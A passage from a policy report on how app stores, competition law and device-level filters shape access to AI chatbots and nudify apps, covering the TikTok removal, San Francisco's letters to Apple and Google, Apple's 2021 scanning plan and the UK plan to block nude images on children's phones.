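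The Supreme Court upheld the law on January 17. TikTok shut off its American service late on January 18, and Apple and Google removed the app. The service came back around midday on January 19, after President-elect Donald Trump promised to delay enforcing the law. Trump signed an order to that effect the next day. Apple and Google did not restore TikTok to their stores until February 13, after the new attorney general had assured them in writing that they would not face penalties.

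During those weeks, people who already had TikTok could watch, post and message as before. They could not update the app, and anyone who deleted it or bought a new phone could not get it back from the store. In early February TikTok began letting Android users download the app from its website. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, estimated that TikTok's American traffic had recovered to about 90% of its earlier level.

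TikTok was out of the stores for only 26 days, too short a time to show what a long removal would do. The removal had little effect in that time, and existing users lost access only when the service itself shut down. Without updates, an app gradually stops working as the phone's operating system changes, and it loses users when they replace their phones. Over a year or two, that could shrink its audience considerably.

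The case also shows that the stores behave differently under a legal order. Apple bargained with xAI over several versions of Grok, but neither store could bargain over TikTok, because only a sale or a change in government policy could end the ban. A president's public promise was not enough for the stores until they had it in writing. The sale went through in January 2026, when a new company with mostly American and other non-Chinese investors took over the US business and ByteDance kept just under 20%.

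### San Francisco's letters to Apple and Google

In July 2026 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters demanding that they remove 13 apps, eight from Apple's store and five from Google's. According to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting from AI nudify* (2026), developers advertised the apps mainly for face-swapping, but investigators found that the apps could put people's faces onto explicit images or make fake nudes.

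Chiu accused the companies of "aiding and abetting" illegal sales of deepfake pornography, because they listed the apps, handled the payments and kept a share. The wording fits AB 621, a California law in force since January 2026. It makes companies liable for knowingly helping to produce fake sexual images of people who did not consent, and it lets public prosecutors sue. A company that keeps serving a deepfake pornography business for 30 days after receiving evidence about it is presumed to be helping it knowingly. A letter that names specific apps therefore makes it much harder for a store to plead ignorance later.

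Apple and Google had 28 days to explain how they would comply, or face possible penalties of at least $25,000 per violation. If a court treated each app as one violation, the minimum for all 13 would be $325,000, a trivial sum for either company. If it counted every sale or every image, the total could be enormous. The companies could argue that a face-swap app sold for jokes is not a pornography business, and that Section 230 protects them.

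Google removed all five apps on its list. Apple removed three of the eight on its own list and began closing their developers' accounts. It told four other developers to fix their violations or lose their listings, which leaves one app unaccounted for. Apple's treatment of those four weakens the suspicion that only a company as powerful as xAI gets a chance to repair its app, though xAI does seem to have had more than one chance.

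Chiu also asked for recurring reviews to stop replacement apps from appearing. Evidence since July suggests this was the harder demand to meet. Both stores were still carrying apps from the concealed network in September, and the Tech Transparency Project found more nudify apps in October, though it searched more widely.

On November 18 the three senators wrote again to question whether Apple and Google could "identify repeat offenders, disrupt coordinated networks, and monitor apps after approval", according to *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2026), from Senator Ron Wyden's office. Apple disputed the senators' claim that teenagers could still get nudify apps from its store, as MacDailyNews reported in *Apple responds to U.S. senators over ‘nudify’ apps on the App Store* (2026).

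Sherman wants state attorneys general to go further, and points to the $17 billion settlement a group of them reached with Meta in August. UltraViolet considers Apple's October rule change only a minimum. This strategy would put pressure on Apple and Google much as Apple put pressure on xAI. Both are large companies with a lot to lose, and the San Francisco letters got apps removed without a trial.

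### Which developers change, and which come back

xAI and DeepSeek both changed their products to keep or regain a listing. Each had a well-known name, many users and plans to stay in business, and each could make the change that was being asked for. The developer in Tokyo who tightened its settings after the Tech Transparency Project got in touch was much smaller, but it also had a business it wanted to keep.

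A developer who builds a simple app on someone else's model has less to lose from removal. An Apple developer account costs $99 a year and a Google account costs $25 once, and the same software can return under a new name, icon and company. The developer loses the old app's ratings and search position, but these matter less if most customers come from adverts. Removal is then a modest business expense, so the threat of it gives the developer little reason to build a filter.

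The Tech Transparency Project's counts are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. The stores removed many of the apps it reported in January, and it found dozens more in April. Some of those may have come from the same developers under new names, and others may have been apps the earlier search missed. Apple and Google could settle the question by comparing the payment details, devices and server addresses behind the accounts they close with those behind new ones, and publishing how often they find the same people.

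Closing the developer's account does more damage than removing one app, but users may still find another supplier. Fontana and colleagues cite a study of three forums where people made fake intimate images, which found that a new American law had not suppressed activity. Removal should still put off casual users, unless the advert that brought them to the app leads them to its replacement a week later.

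## How much AI use never passes through an app store?

The effect of removing a chatbot's app from the stores depends on how many people already use other routes, such as its website, and how easily everyone else could switch. Estimates of the web's share of major chatbot use range from about a sixth, counting sessions, to about three-fifths, counting hours.

### Chatbots in a browser

Anyone with a browser can use a chatbot's website as easily as its app. *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think*, by the marketing agency Graphite, estimated that the web carried 17% of sessions with five leading chatbots worldwide in late 2025, and 25% in the United States. Mobile apps carried the rest.

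Estimates from the analytics firm Sensor Tower suggest that people spend more time on AI websites than in AI apps. *State of Web 2026* (2026) puts time on AI assistant websites in 2025 at 67.8 billion hours, and *AI on Mobile Skyrockets*, a summary of the firm's mobile data, puts time in AI apps that year at 48 billion. The web therefore accounted for 59% of the combined total. The firm's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) gives about 23 billion hours on AI websites in the first quarter of 2026 and projects 36 billion in apps for the first half of the year. If half of those app hours fell in the first quarter, the web's share was about 56%.

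Both results can be right, because people tend to open an app often and briefly but work on a computer for longer stretches. The counting rules also tend to produce higher counts for apps. A web visit lasts until the user has been inactive for 30 minutes, while an app session covers only the time the app is in use. Checking a chatbot five times in twenty minutes could therefore count as five sessions in an app but one visit on the web.

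The session figures have other weaknesses. Graphite found that its web data closely matched eight sites' own records, but it had no way to check its app data. It also discloses that it sells marketing services for search and AI, so it benefits if AI use looks large. The analytics firms disagree even about the web. The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* reports that Similarweb, which supplies Graphite's data, counted 9.5 billion visits a month to AI websites. Sensor Tower's count for early 2026 works out at about 22 billion. Using Sensor Tower's number instead of Graphite's would put the web's share of sessions at over a third, though the two firms may be counting different sites. A newer Graphite estimate of 76 billion sessions in September 2026 doesn't separate web from app, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions*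 (2026).

A store removal would matter most to people who use chatbots only through an app. About 110 million Americans, more than half of the country's chatbot users, did so in 2025, up from 13 million at the start of 2024. Their phones also have browsers, so they could switch to the website in a minute without a VPN.

### Routes that the traffic figures leave out

These counts cover websites and mobile apps but miss several other ways of using AI, so they understate how much AI use happens outside the stores.

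| Route | Who can use it | Skill needed | Share of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website | Anyone with a browser | None | About 17% of chatbot sessions, 56% to 59% of hours |
| Desktop program | Anyone with a computer | Installing a program | Missing from the counts |
| Bot in a messaging app | Anyone with the messaging app | Sending a message | Missing from the counts |
| Direct access to a model | People with a developer account | Some programming | Missing from the counts, probably few people but a lot of text |
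| Open-weight model at home | Owners of a fairly recent phone or computer | Moderate, and falling | Missing from the counts, probably very small |
| Sideloaded app | Mostly Android users | Getting past some warnings | With rival stores, under a tenth of Android downloads |
| Rival store | Android users, and iPhone users in the EU and Japan | Installing the store first | Small, except in China |

People can download desktop AI programs from the AI company's own website as well as from app stores. Burrus (2026) points out in *As Competition Enforcers Gather, They Should Open the App Store Gates* that "no one needs permission from Microsoft or Dell" to install software on a laptop.

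Users can send text or photos to a bot in a messaging app as they would to a contact, and the bot replies using a model that the developer runs on a server. The app store reviews the messaging app but not the bot. Apple could press the messaging company to remove an abusive bot, but removing the messaging app would cut off everyone who uses it to talk to their family. Some of these bots are mainstream products. For example, Meta has put its assistant inside WhatsApp and Instagram, and that assistant is not one of Graphite's five chatbots.

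AI companies also sell programmers direct access to their models. The programmer's software sends a request over the internet and receives the model's reply, with no app or web page involved. Few people do this, but one programmer can build a service that thousands of others use. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* notes that a model can process much more text without any rise in the number of sessions, so session counts are a poor measure of this route.

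The estimate for sideloading and rival stores comes from the Department of Commerce's figure for Google Play, which covers all apps, and AI apps may differ. The estimate also doesn't apply to China, where people mostly get their apps from stores run by Chinese companies.

### What a phone or laptop can run by itself

A model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a device has to hold the list in memory while the model works. Compression can shrink each parameter to about half a byte with a modest loss of quality. The memory a model needs is then easy to work out:

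- 8 billion parameters take about 4 gigabytes.
- 30 billion take about 15 gigabytes.
- A trillion, roughly the size of the largest open-weight models, take about 500 gigabytes.

An ordinary phone at the end of 2026 has perhaps 8 to 12 gigabytes of memory, and the operating system and other apps need some of it, so it can run a model of about 3 to 8 billion parameters. A laptop with 16 gigabytes can run a somewhat larger one, and a laptop with 32 gigabytes can run a model of about 30 billion.

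Speed is the other limit. In the simplest design, the processor reads the whole list for every word or piece of a word it produces. A laptop that reads 100 gigabytes a second could produce at most 25 words a second with the 4-gigabyte model, which is faster than most people read. The 500-gigabyte model would take five seconds a word, even if it fitted in memory. Some designs read only part of the list each time, so they run faster but need just as much memory.

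Small models can chat, summarise, translate and stay in character, which is most of what a companion chatbot does. They make more mistakes than the best chatbots. The strongest models, long tasks by AI agents and high-quality video generation still need a server.

Making a fake nude takes far less computing power than running a leading chatbot because image models are much smaller. Some popular open-weight image models have only a few billion parameters. Laptops with a good graphics chip can alter a photo without a server, and so can some phones. Steel (2026), in *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents*, mentions phone and computer programs that place real people in generated pictures. Websites that host open-weight models can withdraw the files, but not the copies people have already downloaded.

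Most people who want sexual deepfakes don't need to run any software on their own computers. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of the message board 4chan, reports that face-swap tools once required technical expertise, but that newer image models and ready-made services have made the barrier to entry "remarkably low". It cites an audit of 20 websites that sell fake nudes. Cole (2025), in *New Research Shows Deepfake Harassment Tools Spread on Social Media*, reports that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and online abuse, examined 31 websites for making sexual deepfakes and counted 21 million visits in total. People could find such tools with simple searches on Google and Bing.

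### How teenagers reach nudify tools

Chad Steel, a digital forensics researcher at George Mason University, surveyed 557 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 in January 2025 and published the results in March 2026. He found that 55.3% had used a nudification tool to make at least one image, most often of themselves. He also found that 54.4% had received such an image, and 36.3% said someone had made one of them without their permission. Most who used the tools did so only occasionally.

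Other surveys have found much lower rates. Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) surveyed 1,314 American teenagers in autumn 2025, and 8% said they had made AI sexual content of any kind. Thorn, a nonprofit that fights child sexual abuse, found in *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) that 6% of teenagers knew that someone had made a deepfake nude of them, a sixth of Steel's rate.

The true national rates are probably closer to the lower figures. Steel drew his sample from a commercial panel, and only 967 of the 9,098 parents who saw the consent form agreed to let their child take part, so the sample may not be representative. But he worded the questions to make embarrassing answers easier to give, which may have drawn some honest answers that other surveys missed.

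Steel did not ask the teenagers how they reached the tools. His questionnaire defined the tools as "smartphone apps, websites, or other software", so a "yes" could mean any of these. *Instagram, Facebook Ran AI 'Nudify' Ads from China, NGO Says* (Purnell, 2026) reports his view that many teenagers already know how to get to the services through messaging apps or websites, and that action by app stores may therefore have limited impact. This is an informed opinion, but his survey can't confirm it.

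The one survey that did ask points the other way. Thorn questioned 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 and found 24 who had made a deepfake nude of someone else. About 70% of them downloaded the tool from their phone's app store, and about 30% did not need to download anything. With only 24 people, the true share who used an app store could be anywhere from half to about 85%. Some of the 24 also named general tools such as Photoshop and Canva, so part of that 70% may be ordinary image editors.

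The stores may therefore be the main route for young people who make these pictures, even though other routes are easy to find. In Thorn's group, 71% had learned about the tools on social media and 53% through a search engine, and either could as easily have led them to a website.

### Competition law opens phones to other stores

The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA) is a competition law for the largest technology companies, and Apple and Google have had to comply with it since March 2024. Bruegel's *Entry and competition in mobile app stores* explains that the law requires them to allow rival stores on phones and let developers offer apps directly from the web. The DMA covers only users in the EU. In April 2025, the European Commission fined Apple €500 million for stopping developers from directing customers to cheaper offers outside the App Store. It has also charged Apple and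 Google with further breaches.

Japan's Smartphone Software Competition Promotion Act took full effect in December 2025. It requires both companies to permit rival stores and other payment systems.

Other countries are moving in the same direction at different speeds. The UK's competition authority has given Apple's mobile business a special legal status that lets the authority impose rules on it later, and the US Justice Department is suing Apple, alleging an illegal monopoly. South Korea's law covers payments, so it affects what developers pay but not which AI apps people can install.

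### Apple and Google keep some central control

Apple still reviews iPhone apps distributed outside the App Store. The review, called Notarization, is lighter than the App Store's, but Apple can use it to refuse an app.

The DMA limits the grounds on which Apple can refuse outside apps. It allows measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate to protect the integrity of the phone or its operating system. A nudify app doesn't damage the phone, so Apple would find it hard to justify a refusal on that ground. Japan's law also accepts the protection of minors as a reason for restrictions, which gives Apple and Google more room to block harmful AI apps there.

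Google is gaining new control over Android apps. Its developer verification rules, which go global in January 2027, apply to every certified Android device, meaning phones that ship with Google's own apps. Under the plan Google announced in 2025, developers would have to pay a fee and show government-issued identification, or their apps would be blocked from those phones. Google has since left users a slower way to install unverified apps.

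Google describes the system as an extra layer of security that "deters bad actors". The digital-rights group EFF replied that Google can't tell from a driving licence whether an app is safe. EFF expects volunteers, and people who don't publish under their legal names, to give up on Android. F-Droid, a store for free and open-source apps, has made similar objections. EFF also warns that governments will demand access to the list of names, a serious risk for someone who writes privacy software under a repressive government.

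Verification could make it harder for banned developers to return under new names, including outside Google Play. It wouldn't affect their websites.

### Does security require a single store?

Competition policy makes it harder to enforce AI safety rules through app stores. If Google Play rejects an AI app, its developer can offer it to another store, which may have looser rules and need the business.

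Apple and Google argue that tight control over distribution keeps users safe. Apple used this argument against two bills in Congress that would have forced it to allow competing stores. In *Me on App Store Monopolies and Security* (2022), the security expert Bruce Schneier called the companies' claims "both false and disingenuous". He argued that a monopoly store can't protect users from every risk, that it often keeps out tools that improve security, and that the dangers of sideloading are small compared with its benefits.

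Burrus adds that personal computers have developed strong protections despite decades of open software distribution. He thinks competition would make the stores safer, because a careless one would lose customers. He is counsel to the Coalition for App Fairness, whose members, including Epic Games and Spotify, would gain from rival stores. But the face-swap audit found failures in both existing stores, which supports part of his case.

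The argument is strong for malware and much weaker for nudify apps. A phone's operating system limits what any app can do to the phone's owner, wherever the app came from, and owners have good reason to choose a store that keeps malware out. A nudify app does what the phone's owner wants and harms someone else. People who want one will choose a store that allows it, so competition between stores favors lax ones.

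Competition between app stores could help with rules that protect the user. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, expects rival stores to compete on how they select apps, and gives a store for children as an example. A parent could pick one that lists only chatbots with strict limits, which would work as long as the child couldn't add a second store. Bruegel also thinks rules against dangerous services need careful enforcement, so that they don't become an excuse to keep rivals out.

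Lawmakers could reduce the conflict by writing the AI rule into a law that binds every store. Regulators would then have to supervise more stores than the present two, but still far fewer companies than there are developers. Small stores would find it harder to pay for testing, and a few might ignore the law.

Letting iPhone users install apps from outside Apple's store will probably change most people's habits very little, because Android already allows this and its users still get most of their apps from Google's store. The change will matter most to people who want an app that the main stores refuse, and most of them can already find a website that does the same thing.

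## Can a phone block harmful AI images by itself?

If a phone's operating system checks every picture before displaying it, the check covers pictures from App Store apps, websites and bots in messaging apps. It can use matching, which compares a picture with a list of known illegal pictures, or classification, which estimates what a new picture shows.

### Matching a picture against a list

Matching starts when human analysts confirm that a picture is illegal. They work at organisations such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child abuse images and works to remove them. Software then converts the picture into a fingerprint, a short string of digits, and adds the fingerprint to a list. Companies can use the list without holding the pictures.

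The fingerprint has to survive small changes, because people crop, shrink and compress pictures when they share them. A simple method works like this:

1. The software shrinks the picture to a grey grid of 8 by 8 squares, which removes the fine detail.
2. It writes a 1 for each square brighter than the average and a 0 for each darker one, giving a fingerprint of 64 digits.
3. It compares this with each fingerprint on the list and counts the digits that differ.
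4. If only a few differ, it treats the two pictures as the same.

Real systems take more elaborate measurements, but they also aim to give similar pictures similar fingerprints.

When someone runs a classmate's photo through a nudify app, the result is a new picture that isn't on any list, and its fingerprint could match a listed one only by accident. The supply of such pictures is growing quickly. Bergmann (2026) reported in *Großbritannien* that the IWF's count of AI-generated abuse videos rose from 13 to about 3,440 in 2025.

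Matching can still slow the spread of a fake after the victim reports it. SWGfL, a British online-safety charity, supports a proposed national register of digital fingerprints of adults' intimate images shared without consent. Platforms and internet providers would have to use the register to block copies. But whoever made the fake can produce another in seconds, and someone has to report the new one too.

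### Estimating what a new picture shows

A phone can check pictures without a list by using an image classifier, the kind of model that newer web filters use. The classifier gives each picture a nudity score, and the phone blurs or blocks the picture if the score passes a threshold. This takes a fraction of a second and needs no internet connection. For video, the phone repeats the check on frames as they arrive.

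The model can therefore flag a newly made picture, whether it came from a camera or an AI. However, it makes more mistakes than matching, because many innocent pictures, such as a beach photo or a baby in the bath, resemble nudity. Matching makes fewer mistakes because unrelated pictures rarely share a fingerprint. Recognising child abuse images is harder still, because the software must also estimate whether the person is under 18.

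### Apple's 2021 plan

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would match users' photos against known child abuse images, starting in the United States. The plan covered only photos about to be uploaded to iCloud, Apple's online storage. The phone would compute a 96-bit fingerprint of each photo with a neural network called NeuralHash and compare it with a list built into the operating system. Apple said it would include a fingerprint only if child-safety organisations in at least two jurisdictions had supplied it, so that no single government could add entries.

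Apple's design used cryptography to hide individual matches, even from Apple. The phone would attach an encrypted record to each uploaded photo, and Apple could open the matching records only when an account had about 30 of them. Apple's staff would then look at low-resolution copies and, if these showed abuse, close the account and report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports.

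Apple claimed that its system had less than a one-in-a-trillion chance per year of wrongly flagging a given account. In its own tests, 3 of 100 million innocent photos matched by mistake. At that rate, a billion photos would produce about 30 false matches, so a single match is weak evidence against an account's owner. Requiring 30 matches before flagging an account makes a mistake far less likely. If one photo in a million matched by accident, someone with a million photos would expect one false match, but the chance of 30 or more would be below one in a trillion trillion.

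This calculation assumes that the errors are unrelated, but forty near-identical photos of one scene might all falsely match if one did. It also doesn't account for matches that somebody causes on purpose. The threshold also meant that Apple would have taken no action against an account with 29 known abuse images.

Within two weeks of the announcement, a developer had extracted a version of NeuralHash from existing iPhone software, and researchers soon made unrelated pictures with identical fingerprints. In principle, an attacker could send someone a harmless-looking picture that the system would count as abuse. Brad Dwyer of the computer-vision company Roboflow also searched a research collection of about 1.4 million pictures for accidental matches and found two pairs. Two matches among about a trillion possible pairs is a very low rate, but random 96-bit codes would almost certainly have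 produced none.

Apple replied that the extracted version was not the final one, and that a second, secret fingerprint check on its servers would catch forced matches before any person saw them. That reply doesn't address evasion. Jain, Crețu and de Montjoye (2022), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, showed that they could alter more than 99.9% of pictures so that fingerprint systems missed them, while the pictures still looked much the same to a person. Accepting looser matches can compensate for this, but it also flags more innocent photos.

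### "Bugs in Our Pockets" and Apple's withdrawal

*Bugs in Our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson, Bellovin et al., October 2021), by fourteen security and cryptography researchers including Schneier, is the best-known case against such systems. It is about client-side scanning, which means checking content on the user's own device and reporting what the check finds.

Their central argument is that the system could be used to search for other kinds of images. Matching software works the same way whatever pictures are on the list, so a government that gained control of the list could add a protest poster or a banned cartoon. Users could not check the list because it is secret. Only company policy would limit it to child abuse images, and a government can order a company to change its policy.

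The researchers also objected that client-side scanning would check everyone who uses the device, whereas a wiretap normally requires suspicion of a particular person. It would put the scanning software on the devices of people who want to defeat it, and add code that criminals, hostile states or a controlling partner might exploit. They expected determined offenders to find ways around it, so that most of the harm would fall on everyone else.

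Supporters of scanning think institutions can supply the missing limits. Levy and Robinson (2022), senior technical officials in British intelligence and cybersecurity, argued in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* that client-side scanning could be safe in many situations if designers dealt with its risks. They favoured safeguards such as having several child-protection organisations control the list, much as Apple had proposed. The disagreement is mostly about whether such safeguards would withstand pressure from a determined government, which better engineering can't settle.

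Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022, telling WIRED that companies could protect children without combing through personal data. In a 2023 letter to the campaign group Heat Initiative, it made nearly the same argument as its critics, warning that scanning for one type of content could lead to bulk surveillance.

### What iPhones and Android phones do now

Apple kept another feature it announced in 2021, Communication Safety. It uses classification, and Apple receives neither the pictures nor any notice that the phone has detected something. Google offers a similar feature called sensitive content warnings. The table draws on Apple's and Google's support pages, and on Android Authority for which accounts can switch off Google's warnings.

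| | Apple's Communication Safety | Google's sensitive content warnings |
|---|---|---|
| On by default for | Under-18s | Supervised children and unsupervised teenagers |
| Works in | Messages, AirDrop, FaceTime, contact pictures, shared albums, and some other apps when a child picks a photo to share | Google Messages |
| What the phone does | Blurs the picture and shows warnings | Blurs the picture and shows a warning |
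| Who can switch it off | A parent | A parent, or an unsupervised teenager |

In both systems the child can usually continue past the warnings. Apple shows several warnings and suggests contacting a trusted adult, but a child of 13 or over can then view or send the picture. If a parent has set a passcode, a younger child needs it to view the picture. Google's *Sensitive content warnings for supervised users* describes a "speed bump" that appears when a child tries to open a blurred image. It offers help and a way to block the sender.

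Apple (2026) extended Communication Safety to gore and violence in iOS 27, this autumn's version of its phone software. Children can also now report the sender of a nude picture, and the picture goes to Apple for review only if the child makes that report.

The biggest gap is in which apps and features the filtering covers. In June 2026, the UK government's *New plans to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images* criticised Apple's nudity detection for not covering the camera, search or third-party messaging services. Apple lets other developers use the detector in their apps, but they don't have to. An online safety expert quoted in TechRadar's *Apple's new Child Safety features* saw "genuine progress" but said the features "don't get to where the harm is happening".

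Accuracy is harder to judge because no outside group appears to have measured how often either system errs. Google warns that its feature may flag pictures without nudity and miss pictures with it, but gives no error rates, and Apple doesn't seem to publish any either. A research team could test the detector that Apple gives developers on a labelled set of adult nudes, beach photos and medical images, and report both kinds of error by age and skin tone. The uneven results in the face-swap audit are a good reason to do this before a government makes such filters compulsory.

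In August 2025 HMD, the Finnish company that makes Nokia-branded phones, launched the Fuse, a children's phone, in Britain. It comes with HarmBlock, software from the British company SafeToNet that blocks nudity in the camera, apps and livestreams. SafeToNet says children can't tamper with the software and that no data leaves it.

A manufacturer can build image blocking into Android because it controls the version of the system on its phones. On an iPhone, only Apple could do the same, since iOS keeps apps from inspecting what other apps display.

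SafeToNet's chairman, Richard Pursey, calls HarmBlock "a proven example", and the UK government cited it as evidence that blocking is achievable, but the announcement gives no test results. Months earlier, in November 2025, a minister said the government was still building evidence on how well device controls work, according to *Mobile Phones* (2025) on Parallel Parliament, a site that republishes parliamentary records. That December, a peer reported that officials were unsure whether software for blocking child abuse images worked, according to the same site's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025).

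### The UK plan on nude images

The plan came from a strategy on violence against women and girls that the government published in December 2025. IWF's *AI nudification app ban and on-device protections for children welcomed* shows that ministers announced it alongside a ban on nudify apps, so the two measures were separate from the start.

On June 8, 2026, the prime minister, Keir Starmer, gave Apple and Google three months to block nude images on children's phones and tablets, including devices already in use. If the companies did not act, the government would legislate, with fines and, as a last resort, possible criminal liability for executives.

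On September 8 the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, told Parliament that the companies had made "significant commitments", including progress on blocking nude images instead of blurring them. She said they did not match the scale of the problem, and committed the government to a law on devices. Apps that children use would also have to prevent them from seeing or sharing nudity, according to *Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online*.

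The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026) sets out three principles for the law:

- It must be impossible for anyone under 18 to take, view or send nude images, in the camera and in other companies' apps as well as in the phone's own features.
- The filters must be on by default, so that parents don't have to do anything.
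- An adult who wants to take, view or send nude images must first prove their age through a robust check.

Apple says its British settings already turn on Communication Safety and a web filter for children and for adults who haven't confirmed their age. The new law would extend this approach to the whole phone and remove the child's option to continue.

Apple said it supported the goal of fighting exploitation and had briefed officials on planned upgrades. Google said it was pleased to have made progress (Tech Times UK, *UK To Force Apple and Google To Stop Kids Viewing Explicit Images*, 2026). Nandy gave no date for the legislation (Stanciuc, *UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids*, 2026). No bill appears to have followed by early December, and ministers have said they will reconsider whether they need one if the companies make the changes first.

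### The evidence on self-generated images

The best argument for device-level filtering is that much abuse begins on the child's own phone. In sextortion, offenders persuade, trick or blackmail children into photographing themselves, then threaten to publish the pictures unless the child sends more images or money. The IWF and other charities call the pictures "self-generated", although many of the children acted under pressure.

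Nandy told MPs that children had generated 91% of "these images" themselves, in a passage that the official record, Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026), now marks as corrected. According to her department's announcement, 91% of the Internet Watch Foundation's child sexual abuse reports in 2024 contained self-generated content. That is a different claim, because a single report can cover a web page with many pictures, only some of them self-generated.

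Report Remove, an IWF service for under-18s who want their own pictures taken off the internet, received 19 reports of sextortion in 2022 and 394 in 2025. It received more in the first six months of 2026 than in all of 2025. Some of the increase may be due to more children hearing about the service, but that is unlikely to explain a twentyfold rise in three years.

A block in the camera would act before the picture exists, whereas matching against a list of known images works only after somebody has found the picture and added it. The block would also work without the offender's cooperation, because the filter is on the child's phone. The National Crime Agency, which leads Britain's work against organised crime, supports device controls for this reason. The charity Barnardo's says about one in seven girls aged 13 to 15 have been asked for a nude photo of themselves.

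These figures measure the size of the problem, but not how much of it a filter would prevent. An offender who is already manipulating a child could tell the child to use another device. The June request covered phones and tablets, so a family laptop might be outside the rules, though the September announcement referred to safeguards on "all their devices". British teenagers with home filters saw no less sexual material, which is discouraging. But that evidence is about what children look at, and a child under pressure to send a photo may be glad if the phone blocks it.

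### Errors and retries

Lord Nash, a Conservative peer who wants phones to block child abuse images, told the House of Lords in March 2026 that the difficulty was reaching 99% accuracy with false positives under 1% (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). He disclosed that he invests in technology companies.

A filter with a 1% false-positive rate would block about five pictures a day for a teenager who scrolled past 500 harmless ones. Because nude pictures are rare among everything a phone shows, many of the blocks would be mistakes, as with the web filters in Stark's study. Some mistakes would matter more than others, for example if a 15-year-old couldn't photograph a rash for a doctor.

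A filter's misses would matter most when someone is pressuring a child to keep trying. If the filter catches 99% of nude pictures and a child under threat makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is nearly 10%. A filter that locked the camera after several blocked attempts, or showed a helpline number, could reduce that risk without a better classifier.

Errors in a blocking system do less damage than errors in Apple's 2021 system, where a mistake could have led to a police report. Bergmann cites German police figures to show how often detection goes wrong. Almost half of about 206,000 tips from the United States in 2024 were not criminally relevant. Those tips, however, came from a reporting system, and some probably concerned pictures that the software identified correctly but German law allows, so they are a poor guide to how often a phone would mistake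 a beach photo for a nude.

### Privacy, adults and later expansion

The government says the filters must not threaten privacy or collect any data. *Children's phones must block nude images by September, UK says* (2026), from the security company Malwarebytes, summed up the June request as an order to "build something that doesn't exist" without collecting data. The no-data condition looks achievable, because Apple's and Google's detectors already run on the phone. Applying the detectors to every app is harder, because the operating system would have to check pictures in encrypted messaging apps after the phone decrypts them.

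Adults would bear much of the inconvenience. Under the third principle, a phone would treat every owner as a child until they proved they were an adult. In Britain, Apple accepts a credit card, passport, driving licence or one of several proof-of-age cards, but not a debit card. An adult with none of these couldn't view a nude painting on their phone. Adults who did verify might still worry about a record that they had asked for access to nudity, although the record would reveal less than it seems to, because proving one's age also unlocks other services.

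The day after Starmer's announcement, a peer argued in the Lords that surveillance and censorship tools "never remain narrowly scoped". The minister, Baroness Lloyd, answered that the request concerned nudity detection and that adults could switch it off once they had verified their age (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Her answer describes the present plan accurately but doesn't address the peer's concern that the tools' scope could widen later.

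Communication Safety has already expanded from nudity to gore and violence. Few people would object to that, but it shows how easily a company can add categories to an existing filter. In November 2026 a cross-party group led by Nash and Jess Phillips, a former safeguarding minister, proposed that every phone and tablet detect and block child abuse images, including AI-generated ones, regardless of the owner's age. Bergmann reports that devices already sold would get the filter through a compulsory update, and that Nash may try to add the proposal to a planned national security law.

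Nash had sought the same thing in March, before the government set its deadline, so this isn't a clear case of a narrow plan growing. His March amendment also barred the software from sending any data off the phone or identifying the user, which would rule out the kind of reporting Apple planned in 2021 but wouldn't stop a later government from changing what the filter blocks.

Britain has pressed Apple for more access before, and in early 2025 the company withdrew its strongest iCloud encryption from new British customers instead of building a back door. The critics' fear is therefore reasonable, though it applies less to a filter that only blocks images than to one that also reports them.

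### What a nudity filter can do about fakes

A nudity classifier detects nudity from how a body looks, so it can't tell whether an image was made with AI or whether the person shown consented. How much it helps with fakes therefore depends on whose phone it runs on.

The filter is off on the phones of adults who have passed the age check, so it would not stop one of them from making a fake nude of a colleague. The colleague's own phone is not involved, so a filter there would not help either. The UK plan leaves this case to the separate ban on nudify apps.

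A nudity filter could do much more on a teenager's phone. If a boy uploaded a classmate's clothed photo to a nudify service, his phone would block the result, whether it came from an app, a website or a model running on the phone itself. An app store can't block the last two. Other pupils' phones would also block the fake in a group chat, which would limit how far it spread. The filter would probably miss a fake in underwear or a bikini, and he could still make a nude one on an unfiltered computer. Today's features wouldn't stop him, because they act mainly when someone sends or receives a picture in certain apps.

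The filter is weakest against AI images that don't require the child to take a picture. A blackmailer with a nudify tool can make a fake nude from an ordinary school portrait, so the filter on the child's camera has nothing to block. The argument for filtering based on self-generated images assumes that the blackmailer has to get a nude photo from the child.

The cross-party proposal tries to close this gap by putting filters on offenders' phones as well. Those filters would have to recognise new pictures, so they would need to classify each image and estimate the age of the person shown. Nash conceded in March that a 16- or 17-year-old can be hard to tell from an 18-year-old, and suggested starting with a lower age limit. Offenders would also have physical control of the filtered phone and a strong motive to use a different device.

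## Should app stores check ages before minors use AI chatbots?

The UK plan depends on phones being able to identify whether their owners are children. Several American states require app stores to collect the same information for a different purpose. Under their laws, a minor needs a parent's agreement before downloading almost any app, including an AI chatbot. Texas's law was the first to take effect, in late May 2026, and has been in litigation since October 2025.

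### One download under the Texas law

Suppose a 14-year-old in Houston opens her first app store account and asks for a companion chatbot, an app that plays the part of a friend or partner. The Texas Legislature's *App Store Accountability Act* (2025), also called Senate Bill 2420 (SB 2420), sets out what has to happen:

1. The store verifies her age category, which is child (under 13), younger teenager (13 to 15), older teenager (16 or 17) or adult. It must use a "commercially reasonable" method, a phrase the law doesn't define.
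2. The store links her account to a parent's account, after checking that the parent is an adult with legal authority over her.
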